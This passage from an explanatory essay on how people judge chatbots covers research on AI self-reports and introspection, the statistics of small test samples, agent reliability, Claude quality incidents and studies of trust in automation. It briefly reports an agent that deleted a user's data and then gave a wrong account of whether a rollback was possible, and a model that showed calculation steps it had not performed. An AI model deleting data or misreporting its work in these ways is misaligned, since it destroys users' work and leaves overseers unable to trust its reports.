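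In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song and colleagues also examined whether a model can report its own temperature, the setting that controls how much its answers vary. According to the summary in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, the reported temperature followed the style of the text and not the actual setting. For instance, a model that had just written a "factual" sentence generally reported a low temperature. Someone who asks a chatbot why its answers keep changing may therefore get a confident reply about a setting the model can't read.

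### Planted concepts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic researcher Lindsey (2026) changed a model's internal state and asked the model about it, to test whether a model can ever report on that state. Lindsey computed a direction for a concept such as "bread", in much the same way as for a persona vector, and added it to the model's activations at various strengths.

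In the prompt, the researchers told the model that they might plant a "thought" in this way and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported a planted thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best strength and location. In 100 trials with nothing planted, it never reported a thought.

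Lindsey tested whether a planted concept simply makes the model more likely to answer "yes" by planting the same concepts and asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model did not answer "yes" more often. Results were also similar (18% of 50 trials) when the prompt invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, which let it mention the planted word without claiming to have detected it.

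In most trials the model failed. In one trial where the planted concept was "ocean", it reported no injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. Even when the model succeeded, the experiment supports only its report that it detected a thought and its name for the concept. The model often added that the thought felt intense or out of place, and Lindsey warns that such details may be invented.

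Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to the question of why a chatbot wrote something. The researchers inserted the word "bread" into Claude's reply, where it made no sense, and then asked whether Claude had meant to write it. Claude normally said the word was an accident. But if the researchers had also planted the concept of bread in its earlier activations, it said the word was intentional. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, as a real memory of an intention would. The answer was still wrong, because the researchers had chosen the word.

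Follow-up studies in 2026 found similar but limited abilities in open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, planted 821 concepts in two large models from Alibaba and Meta. At the best location, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B reported that a concept had been planted in 53.9% of its coherent replies, but it never named the right concept more than 13.9% of the time. When it named a wrong concept, it said "apple" about three quarters of the time. The models seemed to detect something unusual without reliably identifying it.

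Lederman and Mahowald also found that the wording of the question matters. At one setting, in 29% of trials Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered "yes" more often to the real question, so these false reports don't account for the whole effect. But they show that a planted concept can make a model more likely to answer "yes" to some questions.

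A model's denials are also unreliable, because training affects what it reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that removing the trained tendency to refuse requests from Google's Gemma 3 27B raised its detection of planted concepts from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from zero to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) studied a Qwen model that denied planted concepts in its replies although its activations contained clear signs of them. Adding a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised the model's sensitivity to planted concepts from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false positives.

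In November, *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reported another problem in models that process both images and text. Under one prompt, a model listed the planted concept in 49% of trials as something it had seen. A change to its activations that helped it report planted concepts correctly under one prompt mostly produced false alarms under another.

These experiments are good evidence that models have some access to their internal states. But detecting a planted concept is much simpler than identifying which of many influences led to a decision, which is what Lemkin asked his agent to do.

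### People invent reasons too

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people are also poor at reporting the causes of their behaviour. In one of their studies, passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They chose the pair on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Psychologists call such sincere but invented explanations confabulation.

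The models that favoured the first option in a multiple-choice question did something very similar. Nisbett and Wilson also proposed that people explain their choices using general ideas about likely causes, so an observer would often give the same explanation. The results of Mayne and colleagues fit this pattern, since another model's explanation was nearly as useful as the model's own. Lederman and Mahowald liken models that detect an injection but guess its content to people who notice that something has affected them but invent an account of what it was.

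The comparison has limits. Nisbett and Wilson did not deny that people know about their own plans and feelings. Somebody who decided last night to take the train can usually remember deciding, but a chatbot in a new chat has no record of earlier chats unless the product supplies notes from them. The word "confabulation" also implies that the speaker believes the explanation, and philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot believes anything. Researchers can also run a chatbot many times on the same question with one detail changed, but they can't return a shopper to the moment before the choice.

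### Which self-reports to trust

How far to trust a chatbot's report about itself depends on what the model had available when it generated the report.

| Question to the chatbot | What the reply can draw on | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which commands did you run? | The log, if it is in the context | The log itself |
| Can I restore the data? | Documentation, if the product supplies it | The documentation, or a test on a copy |
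| What did you advise last month? | Saved notes or chats, if the product supplies them | The saved chat |
| What is your temperature setting? | Mostly the style of the text | The developer's settings |
| Why did you choose that? | The conversation, common explanations and perhaps faint internal traces | Repeated runs with the supposed cause removed |

Quoting a log is the safest of these tasks, because the model only has to copy text it has been given. It can still misquote, and readers can't tell from a fluent reply which statements come from a record. In the same conversation, Lemkin's agent was right about the deletion but wrong about the rollback.

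Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* suggests asking a chatbot how confident it is, because if it says its confidence is low, that is a good sign that the answer cannot be trusted. High stated confidence is much weaker evidence that an answer is right.

A chatbot's explanation of its own answer is best treated as a hypothesis. If a chatbot attributes its cautious investment advice to the word "risk" in the question, the user can remove the word and run both versions ten times each in new chats. If the advice is equally cautious either way, the word probably had little effect. The user can't run this test when the chatbot cites a motive such as panic, because there is nothing in the question to remove.

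## How do people judge a chatbot from a few answers?

Most people ask a chatbot a question only once, form an opinion of the chatbot from the answer, and use that opinion to guess how well it will answer other questions. A person who gets a clear explanation of a tax form may then ask about a will. This is reasonable with a human adviser, because we know from experience which skills go together in people. A person who does this with a chatbot is assuming that the first answer was typical for that question and that a chatbot that is good at tax forms is also good at wills.

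### From one question to another

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people generalise from a language model's answer to one question to its performance on another. The researchers took 16,347 questions from 79 tasks used to test language models, in subjects such as law, mathematics and literature. Participants in an online survey estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these before-and-after estimates.

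In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most people did not change their estimate. This was sensible, since a chatbot's right answer about a television sitcom doesn't help much in predicting whether it can do arithmetic. To find more cases where people did generalise, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used more of those pairs in later rounds. When the final version had to pick which of two pairs had changed people's minds, it was right about 81% of the time, so people generalise in fairly regular ways.

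Wrong answers affected people's estimates more than right ones did. On average, BERT predicted a 46% chance that somebody would revise an estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. In one example, a wrong answer to a basic question about colour affected beliefs about a hard chemistry question, but a right answer hardly did.

These habits can make a better model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Someone who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem will probably trust it with all calculus, and will get wrong answers to single-variable problems. A user of the weaker model would never have asked it those problems.

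To test real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's beliefs matched each model's answers:

score = y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the person's estimated belief that it will. The weight α sets how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to miss a right one. The researchers averaged the scores and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. An α of 1 suits somebody who will use a model when it is more likely to be right than wrong, and an α of 99 suits somebody who needs to be 99% sure it is right.

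Of eight models, GPT-4 scored best at the 50% threshold (0.569) and worst at the 99% threshold (0.379). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence. GPT-4's last place is weak evidence for this, because the highest score at the 99% threshold was only 0.392, and the researchers estimated the scores from 500 question pairs, using BERT's predictions in place of people's actual beliefs. There is clearer evidence that people would be overconfident in all eight models. The score at the 99% threshold depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, and judging by the scores, people would have been a little over 60% confident that the model would get those questions right.

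Some of the mismatches may also be due to chance. Llama 2 70B correctly tracked which footballer was playing where in one puzzle and failed on an almost identical one. The failure could reflect a gap in its ability, or the model might have, say, a 70% chance of solving either puzzle. One answer to each puzzle isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Judging by what is hard for people

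An adult who can't add 17 and 25 is unlikely to be good at algebra, because people learn the easier skill first. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose that people judge AI the same way, so they give too much weight to its failures on tasks humans find easy and its successes on tasks humans find hard. In their laboratory experiments, this habit distorted people's expectations and could lead to poor choices about when to use AI, because an AI that fails an easy task may still perform well overall.

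They also ran a field experiment with a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Potential users saw answers that were equally uninformative, but some looked less like the answer a person would expect. For instance, if a parent asked about sleep, an irrelevant reply about car seats would seem stranger than one about bedtime stories. The stranger answers significantly reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their later engagement with it.

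*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) found that ratings of an AI depended more on whether it failed than on how easy the task was. Participants watched the AI try to highlight everyone near a railway track. Missing a person lowered its rating by about 30 points even when the person was barely visible, and by about 12 more when the person was easy to spot. Some of those 12 points may reflect danger, because people who are hard to see are often further away, and the train might still be able to brake before reaching them.

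Ratings don't necessarily predict what people will do, so *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) had 577 US adults bid money to use an AI tool. Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

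| Failures seen, out of 10 | Average bid | Bid that would match the success rate seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column is 50 cents multiplied by the share of successes, which is what a bidder who cared only about average winnings would offer. People bid less after seeing more failures, but their bids differed much less than the success rates would justify. They had to write their own prompts for the new diagrams, so some may have doubted their own skill more than the tool's.

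Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones. The researchers had expected easy failures to reduce bids more, but the difference could easily be chance. Easy failures lowered people's general opinion of AI's usefulness slightly more than hard ones did. On this evidence, a silly mistake may affect what people say about a tool more than what they will pay for it, at least when they have just seen its whole record.

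People also use human behaviour as a guide to what an AI will choose. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) asked people to predict GPT-4o's choices in a series of decision problems, and their average predictions were closer to humans' choices than to GPT-4o's. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated, and still expect this after seeing evidence against it. That seems to conflict with Vafa and colleagues' finding that most answers changed nobody's mind about other questions. Perhaps people start with a general opinion of how good AI is, and one answer is not enough to change it.

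### What a few answers can show

Statistics partly justify reacting more strongly to a wrong answer than to a right one. Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to be a good one that gets 90% of answers right or a mediocre one that gets 60% right. If its first answer is right, the probability that it is the good one rises from 50% to 60% (0.9/1.5). If its first answer is wrong, that probability falls from 50% to 20% (0.1/0.5). A right answer changes the probability less because both chatbots are usually right.

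Comparing chatbots on a few tasks is just as uninformative. If one chatbot succeeds at 80% of tasks and another at 70%, the weaker one will do at least as well in about half of all five-task comparisons.

A long run of successes can also be misleading. A system that succeeds 80% of the time will pass eight independent trials in a row about 17% of the time (0.8⁸), so roughly one in six people who test it this way will see a perfect record. A system that fails 10% of the time will still pass thirty in a row about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). Statisticians use the rule of thumb that after n successes and no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Thirty successes are therefore consistent with a failure rate near 10%, and it takes about 300 to rule out anything much above 1%.

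These calculations all assume that the trials are independent, meaning the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next. Repeated questions in the same chat are not independent, and even new chats may share saved notes about the user. Success on thirty simple emails is also little evidence that a chatbot can handle contracts, whatever the formula gives.

The assumption can also fail because some questions are harder than others. An overall success rate of 80% could mean that a chatbot has an 80% chance of getting each question right, or that it always gets four in five questions right and always gets the rest wrong. In the second case, a person who asks one of the easy questions eight times will see eight right answers but learn only about that question.

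### Any attempt or every attempt

The effect of repetition depends on whether a task needs one success or an unbroken series. Researchers use two measures, which for a single task with success probability p and k independent attempts are:

any of k (pass@k) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

all of k (pass^k) = pᵏ

They average these over all the tasks in a test. The table compares two systems that both succeed 80% of the time overall. One has an 80% chance of succeeding on each task, while the other always succeeds on four tasks in five and always fails on the rest.

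| Attempts per task | 80% chance on every task: any succeeds | 80% chance on every task: all succeed | Same result every time: either measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 51% | 80% |
| 8 | over 99.99% | 17% | 80% |

If a programmer can run each version of the code a chatbot writes and keep one that works, the right measure is whether any attempt succeeds. An airline whose chatbot issues refunds needs every attempt to succeed, because each one moves real money and a correct refund for one customer doesn't make up for a wrong one given to another.

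In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between these two kinds of success for AI agents. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, had 165 tasks that required web browsing, handling files and several steps of reasoning. The second, τ-bench, simulated customer service at an airline. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

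Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. The researchers calculated how consistently it succeeded or failed:

C = (1/T) Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

T is the number of tasks and p̂ₜ is the share of the five runs in which the agent succeeded at task t. Five successes give a task a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the score measures only repeatability.

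Consistency was low for all 15 models, so agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. The larger models were often no more consistent than the smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models can approach a task in more ways. Agents mostly chose similar types of action in each run but took them in a different order.

Other aspects of reliability had improved more. Recent models' stated confidence was closer to their success rate, and they broke fewer of the airline's rules. Most models coped well when the researchers made tools fail 20% of the time, but many had more trouble with reworded instructions. An overall score combining consistency, robustness and the quality of confidence estimates rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA.

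Five runs are also a small sample, which makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task should score 0.36, but its average score from five runs would be 0.49 because it will succeed in all five runs of some tasks by luck. Using temperature 0 may make agents look even more consistent. The study covers only two sets of tasks, with one agent setup for each, so it can't establish how reliable these models are at other work, such as bookkeeping.

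Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person checks its work, but unacceptable when it works unsupervised. This checking may explain why programmers have widely adopted coding assistants despite their mistakes.

### Error bars on test scores

Published test scores have the same problem on a larger scale. If a model has accuracy γ on the kind of question in a test, its score on N questions has a variance of γ(1 − γ)/N. For a model with 80% accuracy, the standard error is 4 percentage points on 100 questions and about 1.3 points on 1,000. A two-point lead on a 100-question test is therefore very weak evidence that one model is better than another.

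*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) explains that two models can be compared more precisely when they answer the same questions. The researchers, who work at Amazon, wanted to know whether making a model cheaper to run had damaged it. Only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong help to answer this. If the two versions are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that gets such a question right.

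Suppose an old version of a chatbot scores 50% on 1,000 questions and a new one scores 48%. Treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of about 2.2 points for the difference, so the drop looks like noise. But suppose the versions differed on only 100 questions, of which 60 went from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, 60 or more of the 100 would go from right to wrong less than 3% of the time, so the new version is probably worse.

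With this method and enough questions, Kübler and colleagues could attribute drops in accuracy as small as 0.3% to real damage. They also found that the rounding effects described earlier flip answers between right and wrong even after changes that should make no difference. Someone who sees a few answers change after an update can't conclude from this alone that the update did harm.

### Complaints that a model has got worse

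People have complained that chatbots are getting worse almost since they began using them. In the first half of 2023, many enthusiasts became convinced that GPT-4 had declined, and in July *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) appeared to prove them right. It compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on four tasks. The June version of GPT-4 was much worse at recognising prime numbers, and the share of its programs that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10% on 50 easy problems.

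Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the tests could not support this reading. All 500 numbers in the mathematics test were prime, so a program that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They tried 500 numbers that were each the product of two primes, and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime", whether or not the number was prime. Neither version did the calculation, although some answers listed the divisors to check as if it had been done. GPT-3.5's guesses had changed in the other direction, so it seemed to have improved.

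The programming result had a similar flaw. The June version had begun adding text around its code, so the output would not run unedited, and the study did not check whether the code itself was correct.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, what it can do with a suitable prompt, from its behaviour, what it does with a particular one. Further training often changes behaviour while leaving capability much the same. They found no evidence of lost capability, though this doesn't prove that none was lost, and they accept that a change in behaviour can be just as damaging to users. A company that ran GPT-4's code automatically would have seen its software break in June, even though the code itself was fine.

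The study's results were also mixed. *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be* notes that both models did slightly better on visual puzzles in June. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou himself said it was very difficult to tell in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*, thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off and people were noticing more flaws. Chance can also make a chatbot seem to get worse. Suppose people try a chatbot on five tasks and subscribe only if it gets all five right. A chatbot with a 70% success rate will get all five right about 17% of the time. Everyone who subscribes has seen a perfect record, but the chatbot will then fail them 30% of the time, so it will seem to have got worse even though it has not changed.

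When a chatbot has many users, some will also have a terrible week with it by chance. If a million people each give an unchanged chatbot ten tasks, and it succeeds at 80% of tasks, about 6,400 of them will see it fail at least six times, so a few hundred forum posts about such failures would not be surprising.

### When the complaints were right

Claude users complained of worse answers in August and September 2025, and the system did have faults. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the problem at first looked like normal variation. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have. Anthropic admitted that its staff had taken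 too long to notice.

The faults were hard to see because they were intermittent. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's notice that one bug affected "a small percentage" of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from August 5 to September 4. If a bug hits 5% of requests and cuts their success rate from 80% to 40%, the overall rate falls only to 78%. Most users would notice nothing, but a few would have good reason to complain.

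Many users suspected that the company was saving money by serving a weaker model at busy times. The company denied ever reducing quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load", as Willison quotes in *Anthropic*, but outsiders had no direct way to check this.

A similar case followed in spring 2026, when programmers complained about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

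- On March 4 the company lowered the default effort level, because the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26 it released an update that was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again at every turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. The fix came on April 10.
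- On April 16 it added an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. This made the code worse, and the company removed it four days later.

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but found the reports hard to tell apart from normal variation in feedback, and its tests did not reproduce the problems at first. The instruction about length had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic ran a broader set of tests after the complaints, and only then did one show a 3% drop.

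A single user could not have measured a drop of that size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 77%, a user would need to run about 2,900 tasks before the change and another 2,900 after it. But the reasoning bug was easier to notice for the users it affected. A programmer who took long lunch breaks would have seen Claude lose track every afternoon, a pattern too regular to be bad luck. Anthropic says that users helped it find the faults by posting specific examples that others could reproduce.

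Some users had stopped believing the company by then. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and complaints that users felt "gaslit". Users' complaints had proved right in two earlier cases, which makes later ones harder to dismiss, but they still need evidence. In July, Grush (2026) complained in *I used to love Claude* that newer Claude models increasingly misread harmless questions as sinister, and wondered whether Claude had "gotten sick of my pointless questions". A new model may well be more cautious than the last without anything having gone wrong. In September, The AI Downside's *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog, described users who felt that models had quietly got worse but could not prove it.

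### Telling chance from change

Developers can now check cheaply whether a model has changed, if its interface reveals the probabilities behind each token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers wobble from one request to the next, so the researchers collect several replies from each period and compare the averages:

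S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ(before) − āᵢ(after)|

Here n is the number of different tokens and āᵢ is the average log probability of token i. To judge whether S is large, they pool the replies, split them at random into two groups, recalculate S, and repeat this many times. If random splits rarely produce an S as large as the original, the model or the system running it has probably changed. At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly check would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for a method that uses test questions.

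The researchers monitored 189 models on ten companies' services every hour for over four months. On Fireworks, they found nine likely changes across 14 models, or about two per model per year. On Chutes, the rate was 0.8. The method detects any lasting change, including new chips or software, but does not show whether the answers got better or worse. It also works only on models that supply the probabilities it needs, and only 23% of the models the researchers could reach through OpenRouter did.

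Other methods need only the text of the replies. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes one that uses prompts for which several tokens are almost equally likely, since a small change in the model will change which one it picks. The paper's own system sends a fixed set of ordinary prompts and accumulates evidence over time using a method that allows repeated checking. This matters because a standard test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, run every day, has a 79% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a month.

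A person who uses the chat app can do a rougher version by hand. They choose perhaps 30 tasks with answers they can check, run them in new chats with memory turned off, and save the results. When they suspect a decline, they rerun the tasks and look at those whose results changed. They need to pick the tasks before seeing how the chatbot does on them, because results on a set of only past successes can only get worse. If the answers need judgement, it helps to have someone else remove the dates and shuffle old and new answers before grading, since a user who suspects a decline will probably mark the new ones more harshly.

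If six results changed, all six would go from right to wrong by chance only 1 time in 64. At least five of the six would get worse by chance about 11% of the time, so a user who saw five get worse and one get better would need to run more tasks before blaming the company.

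## How do these beliefs affect trust and adoption?

The belief that a machine is either exact or broken can lead people both to act on a chatbot's wrong answers (overreliance) and to reject its right ones (underreliance). Suppose a shop owner who believes this copies a wrong tax rate from a chatbot into her invoices, which is overreliance. After she discovers the mistake, she never uses a chatbot again, even for letters it would have drafted well, which is underreliance.

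### Expecting a machine to be exact

Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher at Pennsylvania State University, uses the term "machine heuristic" for the rule of thumb that machines are more accurate, objective and secure than people. In *Machine Heuristic* (2019), Sundar and Kim had 160 people book a flight through an online agent. People were more likely to reveal their credit card details to a machine agent than to a human one. Those who already believed strongly in the heuristic disclosed more to the machine than other participants, but the two groups disclosed similar amounts to the human agent.

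The rule works better for a pocket calculator than for a chatbot, which can get a sum wrong. The users described earlier who thought a chatbot was objective because it wasn't human seem to have applied the same rule.

In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Mary Dzindolet and colleagues had people look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with the help of an automated detector. Participants at first considered the detector trustworthy, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable one. The researchers suggest that people expect automation to be nearly perfect, so they notice and remember its errors. When the researchers explained why the detector might err, participants trusted it more, even when this trust was unwarranted.

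### Aversion and appreciation

The rejection of machines after an error is usually called algorithm aversion, after Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Their participants chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, for example of how well business students would do, and could earn money if the forecasts were accurate. Those who had first watched the model make good but imperfect forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it do better than the person.

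*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports a preference in the other direction. In one of its experiments, people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice, and could revise their guess. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

People gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. The weight is how far someone moves from their first guess towards the advice, so a person who guesses 70 kg, hears 80 kg and settles on 74 kg has given the advice a weight of 0.4. The preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, which made them less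 accurate.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm fail, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion mainly in people who had. Together, the findings fit the shop owner's initial trust and later rejection.

Rejecting a machine after one error is sometimes reasonable. If a deterministic program gets a sum wrong, it will get that sum wrong every time, so one failure is good reason to stop using it for that sum. Nobody can predict students' careers perfectly, so it makes sense to compare a forecasting model's error rate with a person's. A chatbot may not repeat an error when somebody asks the same question again. But as the previous section showed, a wrong answer can be much stronger evidence about a chatbot's quality than a right one, so some loss of trust is justified.

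### Do these findings hold for chatbots?

Researchers developed all four ideas before ChatGPT existed, from work on systems that each did one narrow task. The evidence on language models only partly supports these ideas.

Few people now say that chatbots are nearly perfect. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. Only 2% said that generative AI never makes mistakes, and 70% said it does at least sometimes. Users and non-users gave similar answers. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, had 960 Americans consider scenarios involving a fictional chatbot. Participants were widely aware that a chatbot can make things up, but often unaware of problems that begin earlier, such as in how developers collect data.

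A general belief that machines are exact is therefore unlikely to explain most overreliance on chatbots. A person can know that chatbots make mistakes and still fail to notice one in a particular answer.

Participants in the bidding experiment by Anthis and colleagues showed little sign of strong aversion. If they had punished errors heavily, they would have cut their bids more sharply as failures increased. But bids were low even after a single failure, so participants may have distrusted the tool from the start. The experiment also did not offer them a person as an alternative.

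Zhang and Gosline compared advertising and campaign texts by GPT-4 and human experts in *Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion* (2023). When people did not know who had produced the texts, they rated the AI's higher. Learning that a human had written a text improved its rating, but learning that an AI had generated one did not lower it. This suggests that people favor human work more than they penalize AI work. Participants had no particular reason to think the texts were wrong, so the study does not test what happens after an error.

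Language models can show a similar bias. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) asked several models to rate their trust in a human expert and an algorithm. All rated the human higher, by an average of 5 points for Claude 3 Sonnet and 31 for Llama 3 70B. These models are old, and their ratings aren't evidence of what people think. But someone who asks a chatbot whether to trust an algorithm's forecast may get an answer with the same bias.

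### What people infer from the wording

The probabilities behind a chatbot's tokens provide a measure of uncertainty that users normally don't see. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared this measure with people's confidence in the same answers. They recruited 301 US participants and used GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o.

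The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to its most likely answer to a multiple-choice question, then had it explain that answer. Participants read the question and the explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. In the paper's illustration, the model gives its answer a probability of 46%, while a person who reads the explanation is 95% sure the answer is right.

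The researchers used two measures. The first, calibration error, compares average confidence with the share of answers that were right. It sorts the answers into groups by confidence and averages the differences:

calibration error = Σ (nₘ / N) · |average confidenceₘ − share rightₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. Suppose a person is 90% sure of half the answers, and 60% of those are right. The person is 50% sure of the other half, and 50% of those are right. The error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.15. People's calibration error was much larger than the models', and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because people were too confident.

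The second measure, AUC, shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was given higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so confidence assigned at random scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

| Model and question type | The model's own confidence | People reading its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
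| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People did only slightly better than chance, and their own knowledge helped them little. On the GPT-3.5 questions, they were right 51% of the time with the model's help, while the model alone was right 52% of the time.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the explanations. People were most confident when an explanation began with "I am sure", less confident with "I am somewhat sure", and least confident with "I am not sure". They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, though the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. With GPT-3.5, the typical long explanation had 115 words and the short one 34. People may therefore trust a chatbot's answer more than they should because its explanation is long.

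The experiment may overstate how overconfident people are in everyday use. To cover all levels of confidence evenly, the researchers chose many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone who correctly expected a higher success rate in everyday use would have looked overconfident. This problem affects the AUC results less, because a person who is too confident about everything can still be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. All three models are also well behind current ones.

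Showing people the model's confidence would not remove the problem. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) points out that good calibration doesn't guarantee that a model can identify its own errors. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Similarly, if a model gave every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, people couldn't use that confidence to tell which answers were wrong.

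### Low knowledge and high interest

Wonder at AI can also lead to overreliance. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) studied AI literacy, meaning objective knowledge about AI, in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. The Advertising Research Foundation's *Lower AI Literacy Predicts Greater Receptivity to AI, This Study Finds* defines receptivity as how interested somebody is in having AI complete tasks.

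People who knew less about AI were typically more receptive to it, according to data from different countries and six further studies. In four surveys, people expected the opposite. Those who knew less were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to require human qualities. Their greater receptivity did not come from thinking AI was more capable or more ethical, or from fearing its effects less. The link between knowledge and receptivity changed for tasks that people did not think needed human qualities.

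These people do not seem to be applying the machine heuristic, which would lead someone to trust a chatbot's arithmetic because computers are good at sums. Someone who is amazed by a chatbot's poem is responding to a skill that seems human. The findings are also about interest in using AI, not how well people use it. A newcomer might be eager to try a chatbot and still check everything it produces.

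Tully and colleagues warn that efforts to demystify AI could reduce its appeal, and suggest that some sense of magic may help adoption. Lost appeal hurts a company that sells subscriptions, but whether it hurts users depends on what they would have done with the chatbot. They lose nothing if greater knowledge puts them off using it for a task it does badly. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) raises the concern that emphasising magic may lead people to overestimate what AI can do. In the study of undergraduates described earlier, those who knew more about generative AI were better at predicting where chatbots would succeed.

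### Who checks the answers?

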